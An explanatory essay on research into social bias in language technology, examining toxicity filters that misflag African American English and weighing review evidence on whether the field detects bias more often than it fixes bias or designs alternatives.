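# Why research on bias in language technology finds harms more often than it builds alternatives

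## What do "reactive" and "proactive" mean in research on biased language systems?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems for processing human language, such as translation programs and the large language models behind chatbots. Since the mid-2010s, a growing part of the field has studied social bias in these systems, meaning unequal treatment or portrayal of social groups. Critics call most of this work reactive because researchers take a system that someone else has built, show that it treats a group badly, and sometimes try to repair it. Proactive research would make fairness to particular groups a requirement before anyone designs a system, and use it to decide what to build, or whether to build anything.

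An example makes both words easier to define. Many websites use automatic filters to catch abusive posts, and these filters have long flagged harmless posts written in African American English (AAE). AAE is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, used by many Black Americans and some other people.

### The filter and the first studies of it

Two groups presented evidence of the problem at the same conference in 2019. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a text is. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, though it means the same thing and speakers of African American English (AAE) do not hear it as rude.

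Sap and colleagues then looked for the cause in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, which paid online workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. Tweets with the vocabulary of AAE carried those labels more often (the correlations were 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger). Classifiers trained on the collections reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, which has vocabulary typical of white neighbourhoods. For the "abusive" label in the larger collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Because the dialect labels were a statistical guess from word choice, they also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.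 Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive.

The 46.3% figure counts a tweet as inoffensive only if the workers labeled it that way. If they had already marked some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct, so the true gap may well be wider. Overall accuracy, probably the number a developer would look at first, shows the opposite gap. The same classifier was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, presumably because workers had labeled most of the AAE tweets in that collection "offensive".

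*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained simpler classifiers, one on each of five Twitter datasets, and compared how often they flagged tweets from users with black-aligned and white-aligned language. One classifier labeled 17% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Another labeled 18% and 8% abusive. Black-aligned tweets were flagged more often in nearly every category tested.

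These are raw rates, though, and nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Some of the difference could come from vocabulary, since one reclaimed slur appeared fifteen times as often in the black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word, and most of the gaps shrank. For the reclaimed slur, one classifier labeled white-aligned tweets "hate speech" slightly more often than black-aligned ones. For a common sexist insult, another classifier still labeled black-aligned tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often. The bias remains after this check, but its size depends considerably on the word and the dataset.

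### Where bias enters

A language system is the result of a series of choices, and the filter went wrong at several of them. A team first sets the task, for instance "decide from the text of a post whether it is abusive". That wording leaves out who is speaking to whom. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from one person and hostile from another, and later work on the model cannot recover information that the task excluded.

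The team then gathers examples. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so researchers often search for posts containing words from a list. Davidson and colleagues point out that this method over-represented AAE in one of the collections, because AAE speakers on Twitter happened to use some of the listed words more than other people did.

Next, people label the examples. Sap and colleagues tested this step on 1,351 tweets. When workers saw an AAE tweet with no further information, they said it could offend someone 42.5% of the time. When the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some of the drop may come from a wish not to seem prejudiced. Hiring more expert labellers may not solve the problem. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists flagged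 black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

A model trained on labelled examples learns the labellers' habits. In large language models, this can also happen during tuning, when developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score candidate answers by what people are thought to prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American and mainstream English. The models' scores matched human preferences less well on the African American texts (accuracy was 4% lower on average), and the models often gave the mainstream version a higher score.

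The last step is deployment, when a website picks the score above which it hides a post. A higher cut-off spares more harmless AAE posts but also lets through more of the abuse aimed at AAE speakers, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review of filters across dialects and languages. They have a commercial interest, since two of the three work for a company that sells online safety tools, but the trade-off applies to any filter with a single cut-off. They also found that a language a filter classifies very badly can look the most fairly treated if the tester counts harmless posts wrongly flagged but not abuse missed.

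### Kinds of harm

"Bias" is an imprecise word for these problems. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that many did not explain what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or to whom. Naming the harm is more precise. *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) gives the categories of harm now in use, and the filter fits several of them.

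A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others, as when a filter wrongly flags five times as many harmless posts in one dialect as in another. A representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, or a failure to recognise the group at all. Schools, landlords and courts in the United States have long treated African American English as bad English, and a system that scores it as toxic reproduces that judgement. Blodgett and colleagues argue that this is a harm in its own right, even when it causes no measurable loss.

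An allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. Talat and Blodgett classify the filter's harm as mainly allocative, because removing posts can shut people out of public conversation. They also list psychological harms, citing an experiment in which Black participants who used voice assistants with a higher error rate for Black speakers reported lower self-esteem than white participants did.

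The categories matter because fixing one harm can leave another in place. A website could raise the toxicity score at which it removes posts until it stopped removing those written in African American English (AAE). That would fix most of the allocative harm, but the filter would still score AAE as more toxic than other English.

### Finding and fixing, before and after

The words "reactive" and "proactive" conflate two distinctions. The first is whether researchers find and document a harm (detection) or change something to reduce it (mitigation). The second is whether the system already exists when they start. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of work.

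| | Before the system is built | After the system is built |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the harm | Forecast: work out whose harmless posts a planned filter would flag | Audit: send test posts to the live filter and compare its errors across groups |
| Acting on the harm | Choose a different design, or decide not to build the filter | Repair: adjust the trained filter, its data or its scores |

The audit is the most familiar form of reactive research. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. As outsiders, they could only submit text and see the result. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black". They over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech, and they missed hate speech phrased without slurs.

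Websites are moving to filters based on large language models, and Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, a notice from Jigsaw, the company that runs it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight of these newer systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each post's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. On the n-word, almost every system agreed with the community's labels no better than chance. One of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use in the set. WildGuard was designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, so social media posts are a hard test for it, and 300 posts is a small sample. Still, seven years after the first studies, the newer filters have much the same fault.

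In the same audit, Chance and Chang tried a small repair to ShieldGemma, a Google filter that judges posts against a written policy supplied by the user. They added to the policy a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The filter's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts too, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The filter had become more lenient overall and was no better at distinguishing the two uses.

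That repair is mitigation, and it is reactive because the researchers started from a fault in the result, after Google had already chosen the task, the training data and the kind of model. Such work is usually called debiasing, which means mitigation applied to a finished model, its data or its outputs. Debiasing methods vary a lot in how well they work, but even a perfect one would stay in the right-hand column of the table, because it doesn't address whether a program should judge posts from their text in the first place. People who take "proactive" to mean "doing something about it" will misclassify debiasing as proactive.

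Forecasts are rarer, and the nearest example here is borderline. Davidson and colleagues predicted that using classifiers trained on the five collections to police real posts would result in racial discrimination, and they cautioned against it. The collections already existed, and large platforms were already running similar filters, so only this particular use lay in the future. A full forecast would come before anyone had collected a tweet. Even then it would be detection, and would become part of proactive research only if a design decision depended on it.

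Blacksky, an online community for Black users that connects to the social network Bluesky, uses a different design. Its founder, Rudy Fraser, says in the Berkman Klein Center's *Building Blacksky* (2025) that it matters to "establish our own community norms and then have our own rules". The moderation service attaches labels such as "anti-Black harassment" to posts or accounts and cannot delete anything from the network. According to New_ Public's *Social media's next evolution*, users opt in and can then choose whether a label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. The community can also change the list of labels. The task therefore changes from judging whether text is toxic to answering a narrower question that Black users chose for themselves. This does not guarantee fewer mistakes on AAE posts, but a mistake harms the author less when the post stays up.

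The remaining option is not to build the filter. Blodgett and colleagues observe that people who propose technical fixes tend to assume the automated system should continue to exist. Refusing to build this one has obvious drawbacks, because abuse falls heavily on the same minorities whose posts the filter wrongly flags, and without a filter the work goes back to human moderators, many of them badly paid and harmed by what they have to read. A team could weigh these drawbacks and reasonably decide to build the filter. Its work is proactive because it considers whether to build it while it can still decide not to.

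Whether work is reactive or proactive sometimes depends on where the project began. Telling labellers about a tweet's dialect is reactive if a company does it to relabel an old collection and retrain a filter it already sells, even though it changes an early step in making the filter. The same instruction could be proactive if the team had first agreed with AAE speakers on what the filter was for, perhaps through participatory design, in which the people affected help design the system.

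The call for proactive work comes from inside the field. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) remarked that researchers who looked for racial biases in language systems had "usually found them", and called for proactive approaches to how people collect, label, use and interpret data. They use "proactive" more loosely than the table does, since a team could take great care over the data for a filter without ever asking whether to build it.

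## Does the research really find bias more often than it fixes it?

Field and colleagues read 79 papers, recorded each one's main aim, and remarked that people who look for racial bias in language systems usually find it. The main aim was detecting bias in a system in 22 papers and removing it in 8. These counts seem to support the critics, but "finds more than it fixes" could mean that researchers produce few fixes, that they produce plenty but hardly anyone uses them, or that they repair existing systems often enough but rarely design different ones, and evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for another.

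### Papers on finding and papers on fixing

Field and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for "race", "racial" and "racism". They found 165 papers, dropped those that used the words only in passing, and gave each of the remaining 79 a single label. Only 30 were mainly about testing or repairing a system, with 22 on detecting bias and 8 on debiasing. Of the rest, 18 analysed a collection of texts (for example, how commentators describe football players of different races), 11 assembled one, 11 developed a model, and 9 were surveys or opinion pieces. The gap between detection and debiasing was widest for text representations, the numerical encodings of words and sentences that other programs build on, with nine papers on detection and two on debiasing.

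The single label matters because most debiasing papers also detect bias. Someone who proposes a debiasing method has to measure the bias before and after to show that it works. Field and colleagues therefore had to decide which part of such a paper was the main one, based on the stated contributions and the share of the paper devoted to each. At least one of their decisions is debatable, since they classified a paper by Zhang and colleagues (2020) as detection even though its title includes "Mitigating Discrimination". Moving it would make the count 21 to 9, which is still more than two to one.

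Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, looked at a later year and found a smaller gap. They searched the Anthology's 2022 papers for words such as "bias", "fairness" and "stereotype", screened the 646 that matched, and kept 207 about discriminatory behaviour by language systems. They then drew 50 at random and recorded every solution each paper worked on, so a paper could count more than once. On the most likely reading of their chart, 32 papers worked on measuring bias and 21 on other technical solutions, which fits their remark that most of the technical solutions concerned measurement. They use "technical solution" loosely, though, and one of their examples is a study of how translation systems perform when some languages supply much less text than others, so fewer than 21 papers may have actually attempted a fix.

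Fixing bias nearly always involves measuring it, so any review that counts a paper in both categories will tend to show more detection than repair, even if all researchers fix the bias they find. It is fairer to compare the papers that only look for bias with the papers that attempt a fix. Only one of the 50 papers from 2022 did neither, so at least four must have done both. That leaves at most 28 that only measured bias, compared with 21 that offered a technical solution.

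The same correction reverses a result from software engineering. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) sorted 95 studies and counted 75 on finding bias, 56 on mitigating it and 21 on explaining where it comes from. They conclude that identifying bias gets more attention than mitigating it. But their lists of the studies in each category overlap heavily. According to those lists, 47 studies both found and mitigated bias, 28 found it without mitigating it, and 9 mitigated it without a separate effort to find it. So 56 studies mitigated bias, twice as many as the 28 that only found it.

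Medicine is closer to NLP in this respect. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) reviewed 24 studies, of which 22 reported bias and seven tried to reduce it. Four of the seven reworded the instructions given to the model, and three used debiasing algorithms.

About half of the fairness tools that people can download only detect bias. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 free tools for checking or improving the fairness of machine learning, and 30 of them only detect bias. Of the 13 code libraries listed in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), six only detect bias and seven also mitigate it. The two most popular libraries, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, do both.

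| Sample | Looks for bias only | Attempts a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 79 papers on race in NLP (Field and colleagues) | 22 (main aim) | 8 (main aim) |
| 50 NLP papers from 2022 (Schulz and colleagues) | at most 28 | 21 |
| 24 studies of language models in medicine (Omar and colleagues) | 17 | 7 |
| 95 software engineering studies (Nepomuceno and Petrillo) | 28 | 56 |
| 62 open-source tools (Mim and colleagues) | 30 | 32 |
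| 13 code libraries (Das and colleagues) | 6 | 7 |

The top three rows are about language, and in each of them more researchers stop at finding bias than go on to a fix, by ratios from about 1.3 to 1 to nearly 3 to 1. The bottom three rows are mostly not about language. Of the 95 software engineering studies, 48 used the same table of American census records to predict people's income, and only 10 of the 62 tools support language models. Census records have columns for sex and race, and each prediction is either right or wrong, so a repair has something definite to adjust. One of the best-known repairs, called reweighing, gives some rows more weight than others during training, so that each combination of group and outcome gets a fair share. It is much less obvious what to reweight when the output is free text.

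The claim that fairness researchers produce few fixes is wrong for machine learning in general. Six of the ten approaches that the software engineering studies mention most often are repairs, including reweighing, which ranks first. The claim is more accurate for research on language, which detects bias more often than it fixes it. But the gap is smaller than the raw counts suggest, and its size depends a good deal on how the reviewers picked their papers.

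### How the reviewers chose what to count

The software engineering review leans towards fixes by design. The first kind of study Nepomuceno and Petrillo accepted was one that presents a solution. They left out evaluations of existing fairness tools that added nothing original, and model comparisons without a substantial analysis of fairness. These exclusions probably removed some of the pure detection work in their field.

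The medical review is skewed the other way, toward studies that look for bias, because Omar and colleagues accepted only studies that evaluated demographic bias in a language model. That rule would have excluded a team that trained a fairer medical model without testing it for bias, or one that decided a hospital should not use a language model for some task.

The largest review of this kind has a stricter filter. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, read 189 papers from ten years of the ACL Anthology and three conferences on artificial intelligence and fairness. They first checked whether each paper studied existing AI systems. They also removed work on building fairer systems if it did not examine how AI systems are unfair. This was sensible for their main purpose, which was to see how researchers define bias and which groups they study.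 But it excludes much of what critics mean by proactive research before the counting starts, so the sample is not evidence that such research is rare.

The same review contains the best number for the other side. In 163 of the 189 papers, the researchers designed a new debiasing method or a new benchmark, meaning a standard test that others can run on their own models. Ghosh and Wilson counted debiasing methods, which fix bias, together with benchmarks, which find it, so the figure doesn't show which is more common. It does suggest that most of the researchers did more than point out other people's mistakes, since they produced something others could use.

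Search terms cause a less visible problem. Schulz and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "bias", "fairness", "injustice", "discrimination" and similar terms, but a team that builds a speech recogniser for a neglected language may use none of them. Field and colleagues note that work on languages with little digital text is a large area of NLP, but that few people in it have considered how structural racism or differences in people's lives should affect the design. Much of that work would therefore not qualify as proactive research either. Some of it probably would, and these searches would miss it unless the title or abstract used one of these terms.

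Which conferences a review covers also matters. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they left out conferences on the social effects of AI, where authors with a less technical contribution may prefer to send their papers. Ghosh and Wilson did include one of these, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, but they kept only the 19 papers that matched their query in a search of titles and abstracts. The same query matched 545 papers when it covered the full text.

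Omar and colleagues warn that researchers who find no bias are less likely to publish, which would inflate the share of published studies that find it. Failed attempts to reduce bias may also go unpublished. Six of the seven medical studies that tried to reduce it reported success, and it would be surprising if nobody else had tried and failed. Publication therefore probably inflates both the rate of finding bias and the rate of reducing it, and there is no good way to tell which it inflates more.

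### What researchers mean by finding bias

Counts of papers that find bias make "finding" look more precise than it is. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson read, 155 gave no working definition of bias, or only a mathematical one. Typically, they said that models contain harmful stereotypes, then chose a formula and reported the score. Schulz and colleagues found something similar in the 50 papers they read. Only 22 included any attempt to explain why the behaviour being studied was wrong. The rest either made no moral claim or made one without giving reasons.

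A paper can count as "finding bias" even if researchers only found a difference between two numbers and left open whether it hurts anyone. This may explain some of the gap between finding bias and fixing it. It is hard to fix a problem that nobody has described, and in some of these cases there may not be much to fix.

Reviewers can also be too quick to count a study as finding bias. Omar and colleagues report that 10 of the 11 medical studies on race or ethnicity observed bias. Yet they describe three of the 11 as finding no significant racial difference, one in the tone of generated health text and two in diagnosis. Perhaps those three found a racial difference in something else. Otherwise the figure should be closer to 8 of 11, which is still high.

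Detecting bias is more common than fixing it, but detection is still incomplete. Researchers have concentrated on a few groups and tasks, and for many combinations of the two they have neither found bias nor fixed it. Of the 189 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review, 151 dealt with gender, compared with 57 on race or ethnicity, 36 on religion and 25 on nationality. Most of the papers on gender considered only men and women. Field and colleagues found no papers on race in machine translation or in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word like "she" refers to. Blodgett and colleagues, who counted bias of every kind, had found 8 papers on machine translation and 20 on coreference resolution.

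New models can go untested even for well-studied kinds of bias. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers for *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and observed that most people who published a new language model still did not test it for gender bias. They name OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, as an exception. Usually someone else ran the test later, when the model was already in use. The survey is five years old, and large companies now publish much more about their own testing. But it suggests that the complaint about too much detection is partly about timing. If developers had run the same test before release, they could have used the results while the model was still easy to change.

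### Whether anyone uses the fixes

A published method helps nobody until a developer puts it into a system, and the counts for this step look worse. Only 20 of Ghosh and Wilson's 189 papers recommend ways to apply their findings in real AI systems or in the process of designing them. Ghosh and Wilson did not count sharing code and data, arguing that developers also need to know the conditions in which a method works, which code seldom explains. One of the 20 papers is by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), who showed that gender bias in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, goes beyond the way it draws faces. They gave the program's developers recommendations and told users how to word their requests in the meantime.

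Still, counting what authors write is a weak guide to what companies do. An engineer can take a method from a paper that has no advice section, and good advice can go unread. Ghosh and Wilson also point out that common systems still show biases for which researchers have apparently published solutions, and they infer a gap between universities and industry. That is plausible, but the biases would also persist if companies had tried the methods and found that they did not work well outside the original tests.

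Nepomuceno and Petrillo tried to judge how close each of their 95 studies was to practical use, using the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a technology proven in normal operation. They placed 50 studies at levels 3 to 5, where a method has worked as a demonstration or in a laboratory, 26 at levels 6 and 7, and 11 at levels 8 and 9. It's hard to know how bad this is, because they give no comparison with other kinds of software research, and most academic prototypes in any field never become products. But even in the discipline that publishes the most fixes in the table above, only about one study in nine offered something ready to use.

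Many of the downloadable tools are no longer being updated. Mim and colleagues found that 32% of the 62 tools they examined had code changes in the year before they checked. A finished tool can work for a while without changes, but machine learning software changes quickly, and an unmaintained tool will tend to stop working with the newer models that most need checking.

Das and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, for projects that used any of their 13 libraries. They began with 1,885 candidates and ended with 204, some of which were exercises by people learning the subject. GitHub hosts more than 420 million projects, though the comparison is a little unfair, since most of those have nothing to do with machine learning, and Das and colleagues deliberately left out practical projects with a single contributor. They also saw use of the libraries growing over time.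 Users who posted questions often asked what fairness meant in their situation and how to check the result after applying a repair.

All of this is consistent with the complaint that researchers produce fixes and few developers adopt them, but it isn't conclusive, because public searches don't cover the code that matters most, which belongs to the companies behind the large language models. A company could be using a published debiasing method in a product with millions of users without appearing in these counts.

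### How many new designs there are

The remaining version of the claim is that researchers rarely design a different system, or ask whether anyone should build one. Field and colleagues' table might seem to contradict this, because it lists 11 of the 79 papers under "develop a model". If those models were designed around the needs of a racial group, proactive papers would outnumber debiasing papers.

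Judging by their titles and tasks, most of them aren't. Four of the eleven predict the race or other traits of Twitter users, two detect racist or hateful text, and one extracts reports of hate crimes from local news. Field and colleagues note that some critics would prefer that nobody build systems that guess people's demographics. Two papers come closer to protecting people. Xu and colleagues (2019) worked on rewriting text so that it reveals less about its author. Tan and colleagues (2020) worked on repairing finished models, altering word endings to expose and then reduce the models' mistakes with nonstandard English.

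The better candidates are under other labels in the table. Gupta and colleagues (2020), listed under collecting data, were preparing a conversational program to explain heart failure to Black and Hispanic patients. They chose the users before building anything and consulted doctors and other health workers, although they left discussions with patients for later. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018), listed under debiasing, wrote new rules for analysing the grammar of African American English because the existing categories had no place for some of its constructions. The new rules change what the system is supposed to recognise, long before there is a finished model to adjust. Counting even these two of the 79 papers is generous, since neither team seems to have asked the people affected whether they wanted the system.

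At most one paper in Schulz and colleagues' sample is of this sort. *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?* (Søgaard, 2022) discusses rules for how people develop and use language technology, and its title at least raises the question of what the field should stop building. The other 49 papers all worked on measuring bias or on a technical solution. Schulz and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on technical fixes and expected this result, but a sceptical reader can check it against their list of titles.

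Software engineering gives the clearest view of timing, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo recorded the stage of a project at which each of 95 studies would apply. They counted 46 studies under implementation, 38 under testing and 24 under design, with some under more than one stage. Many of the design studies concern preparing the data for a system that somebody has already decided to build. Only 7 studies addressed planning. On a separate list of stages for machine learning projects, only 6 addressed problem definition, the point at which a team decides what the system is for. Allowing for overlap, 10 of the 95 studies addressed at least one of these early stages, and three of those 10 are broad enough to appear under every stage of software development.

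Selection is less likely to explain this result. Ghosh and Wilson's screening would have removed a new design that did not begin with an old system's faults. But Nepomuceno and Petrillo had no such rule, and Field and colleagues kept any paper that engaged seriously with race. New designs had a fair chance of entering both samples, and few did. The searches would still miss projects whose authors never mention race or fairness, so the true number of new designs is higher than these counts by an unknown amount.

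The claim is therefore best supported when it means that research produces few new designs. It is probably also true that few fixes are adopted, but the evidence is indirect, mainly because so much of the relevant code is private. People usually take the claim to mean that there are few fixes, and this version has the weakest support. It is moderately accurate for research on language but wrong for fairness research as a whole, where fixes are common and decisions about what to build are rare.

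## Why does academic research reward finding bias?

Researchers have good reasons to test existing systems for bias instead of designing new ones, some of which have little to do with careers. Showing that a fault exists takes less evidence than showing that it doesn't. According to surveys, people who study racial bias rely heavily on a few ready-made test sets, and fairness research attracts a different mix of people from the rest of NLP. The most familiar complaint is that reviewers and hiring committees prefer papers that find bias, which is plausible but has much weaker support.

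### The burden of proof

If a tester sends a filter 300 harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and the filter wrongly flags none of them, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the filter's error rate on such posts is below about 1%. A filter with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 independent posts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a website with a million harmless AAE posts a day, that error rate would mean 10,000 wrongly flagged posts a day. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 posts without a mistake.

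One wrongly flagged post refutes the claim that the filter never flags harmless posts, but showing bias requires comparing groups, because the filter may make the same mistake with everyone's posts. A large gap can be detected with few posts. With the error rates that Sap and colleagues measured (46.3% for AAE tweets and 9.0% for white-aligned ones), about 22 inoffensive tweets from each group would be enough to detect the gap four times out of five. Showing that a filter treats two groups almost equally takes far more tweets. If it wrongly flagged about 9% of the tweets in both groups, the tester would need roughly 6,300 from each to measure the difference to within one percentage point. Even then, the result would cover only one dialect, one kind of post and one version of the filter.

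Some bias measures can only give evidence that bias exists. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) introduced SEAT, a test of whether a model's numerical encodings of sentences associate some social groups more closely than others with particular traits. Newer models seemed less biased than older ones on SEAT. The paper warns against taking this as good news, because SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence", and because the models had learned from ordinary text without any controls for bias. The results also varied in odd ways between models and kinds of bias, so the bias SEAT detects may not extend beyond the words and sentences in the test.

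Running many tests creates the opposite problem. If a system has no bias and researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one test wrongly indicates bias. Tests of the same model often overlap, which usually lowers this figure, and a single team can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence from each test (a 0.25% level instead of 5% brings the overall risk back to about 5%). The correction doesn't help if 20 teams run one test each and only the team with a positive result publishes. Still, false alarms tend to be small differences that barely pass the threshold, so chance is not a serious explanation for a gap as large as the one Sap and colleagues measured.

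The burden of proof makes repairing bias look harder than detecting it, but only when the repair is ambitious. Someone who claims that a model is now fair faces the 300-post problem for every group and task. Most people who publish debiasing methods claim only that the score on some bias measure went down, which is about as easy to show as the original bias. This may help explain why debiasing papers are fairly common while systems that come with a promise of fair treatment for a particular group are rare. Reforming academic culture would not remove the heavier burden of proof for ambitious repairs.

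### Cost and access

Testing a model that someone else has built can take very little work. Chance and Chang's audit of newer filters needed 300 labelled posts and eight existing systems. Often, researchers don't even need to collect posts. Among the 79 papers on race in NLP that Field and colleagues surveyed, 11 used lists of names from three earlier studies, 10 used keywords such as "Black woman", often placed in templates like "I am a ___", and 9 used the same set of tweets, or the statistical tool behind it, to infer which tweets resembled the language of a racial group.

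Researchers also reuse lists of names. Some of the names come from a 1998 psychology experiment in which introductory psychology students judged which names were more likely to belong to white or Black Americans. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues used these names in a test of word associations, but dropped some of the African American names that were too rare in the text they were studying. Field and colleagues found that later researchers who took names from this test never mentioned the missing ones. They also note that none of the three common sources records self-reported race. A collection of tweets with that information was available, but few people used it.

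Designing a system for a particular group takes more work than testing an existing one for bias. The team has to learn what people need, collect text with their consent, train the system and test it with them. Collecting the data can also be risky. In 2019, IBM released a set of a million photographs with measurements of people's faces, partly in response to evidence that face recognition worked worst on darker skin. The photographs came from Flickr, and some of the users, who had not explicitly agreed to this use, sued IBM. Field and colleagues warn that NLP researchers could easily repeat the mistake if they profile social media users to build more diverse datasets. The IBM case is extreme and comes from another field, but testing a model with templates such as "I am a ___" doesn't carry that legal risk.

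Researchers also tend to test older or less capable models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, education and programming. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies on assumed test dates, generally 180 days before publication, because most papers don't give one. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

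Gringras and Salahshoor list price and access as possible causes, but they measured neither and did not look at bias research separately. The heavy reuse of free test materials is therefore documented, while the explanation that researchers test existing systems because it is cheaper is only plausible. Cost probably makes some difference, but we lack the comparison of budgets and staff time that would show how much.

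### Reviewers, citations and deadlines

Publishing matters to nearly everyone in the field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 89% described their jobs as "publication-oriented", as did 62% of those who worked in industry. Americans were overrepresented, and many respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, but that seems unlikely to explain such a high figure.

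The survey suggests that researchers misjudge one another. Two-thirds agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but respondents underestimated this share by 19 percentage points on average. Researchers who underestimate how critical their colleagues are may keep producing work that few of them admire. For instance, someone might build another benchmark because reviewers seem to like benchmarks, when many reviewers are tired of them. This is speculation, though, and the survey does not establish that finding bias is the best way to get published, because respondents were judging the field as a whole, not papers on bias.

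Citations are a second possible reward. Everyone who runs a benchmark can cite it, whereas a system built for one community may be useful to few other researchers. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on bias in AI and found that citations were very unevenly distributed, with a median of 9 and a mean of 93.5. In the most cited paper, with 5,913 citations, Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm used to manage patients' health care. In the second, Bender and colleagues warned about the dangers of large language models, and in the third, Dwork and colleagues proposed a mathematical definition of fairness. None of the three papers presents a system designed for a particular group.

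Three famous papers are weak evidence about what a typical researcher can expect. Shrestha and colleagues sorted papers by subject but did not separate detection from mitigation, so we can't tell from their data which earns more citations. Papers on general fairness had a median of 13 citations, compared with 6 for papers on language models and NLP. If the difference reflects what other researchers find useful, a general method is better for a career than a tool for speakers of one dialect, which would especially discourage proactive research. But some of the difference may be due to age, because work on language models grew quickly after 2022 and many of those papers have had little time to collect citations. Some specialised work is also cited more often, since papers on health had a median of 10.

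Reviewers' preference for novelty probably matters too, though it doesn't obviously favour detection. Most of the papers that Ghosh and Wilson read introduced a debiasing method or a benchmark, and either would count as new. The preference is more likely to discourage maintenance, such as repeating someone else's test on a newer model or keeping a debiasing tool working. That would fit with the fact that most of the downloadable tools had gone a year without code changes.

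A mitigation paper, unlike a detection paper, must also show that the system still works. This is reasonable, since a filter that flags nothing treats everyone equally but is useless. However, the requirement can penalise a good repair if the labels are biased. If labellers wrongly call 100 harmless tweets offensive in a set of 1,000 AAE tweets and label the rest correctly, a filter that repeats their mistakes scores 100% on accuracy, while one that judges every tweet correctly scores 90%. A reviewer who compares the two scores will conclude that making the filter fairer reduced its accuracy by ten percentage points, when the second filter is better at the task. How often reviewers reject repairs for this reason is unknown.

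Deadlines are the last of these pressures. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. The sample was hand-picked, so the figure is only a rough guide. A researcher who tests a model with templates can finish while people still use it, then run the same templates on its successor. A team that spends two years working with a community may publish a system built on a model that people no longer use. This seems very likely to push people towards quick tests, especially students who need papers before they graduate, but the audit didn't compare how long different kinds of project take.

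### Do researchers exaggerate the failures they find?

If finding faults is good for a career, researchers may be tempted to exaggerate them. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that people in NLP often describe the best current systems as much weaker than they are. One of the main examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who showed that small automatic additions to a reading comprehension test could fool computers but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer system scored 89 and 69. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current systems, including in an award-winning 2020 paper.

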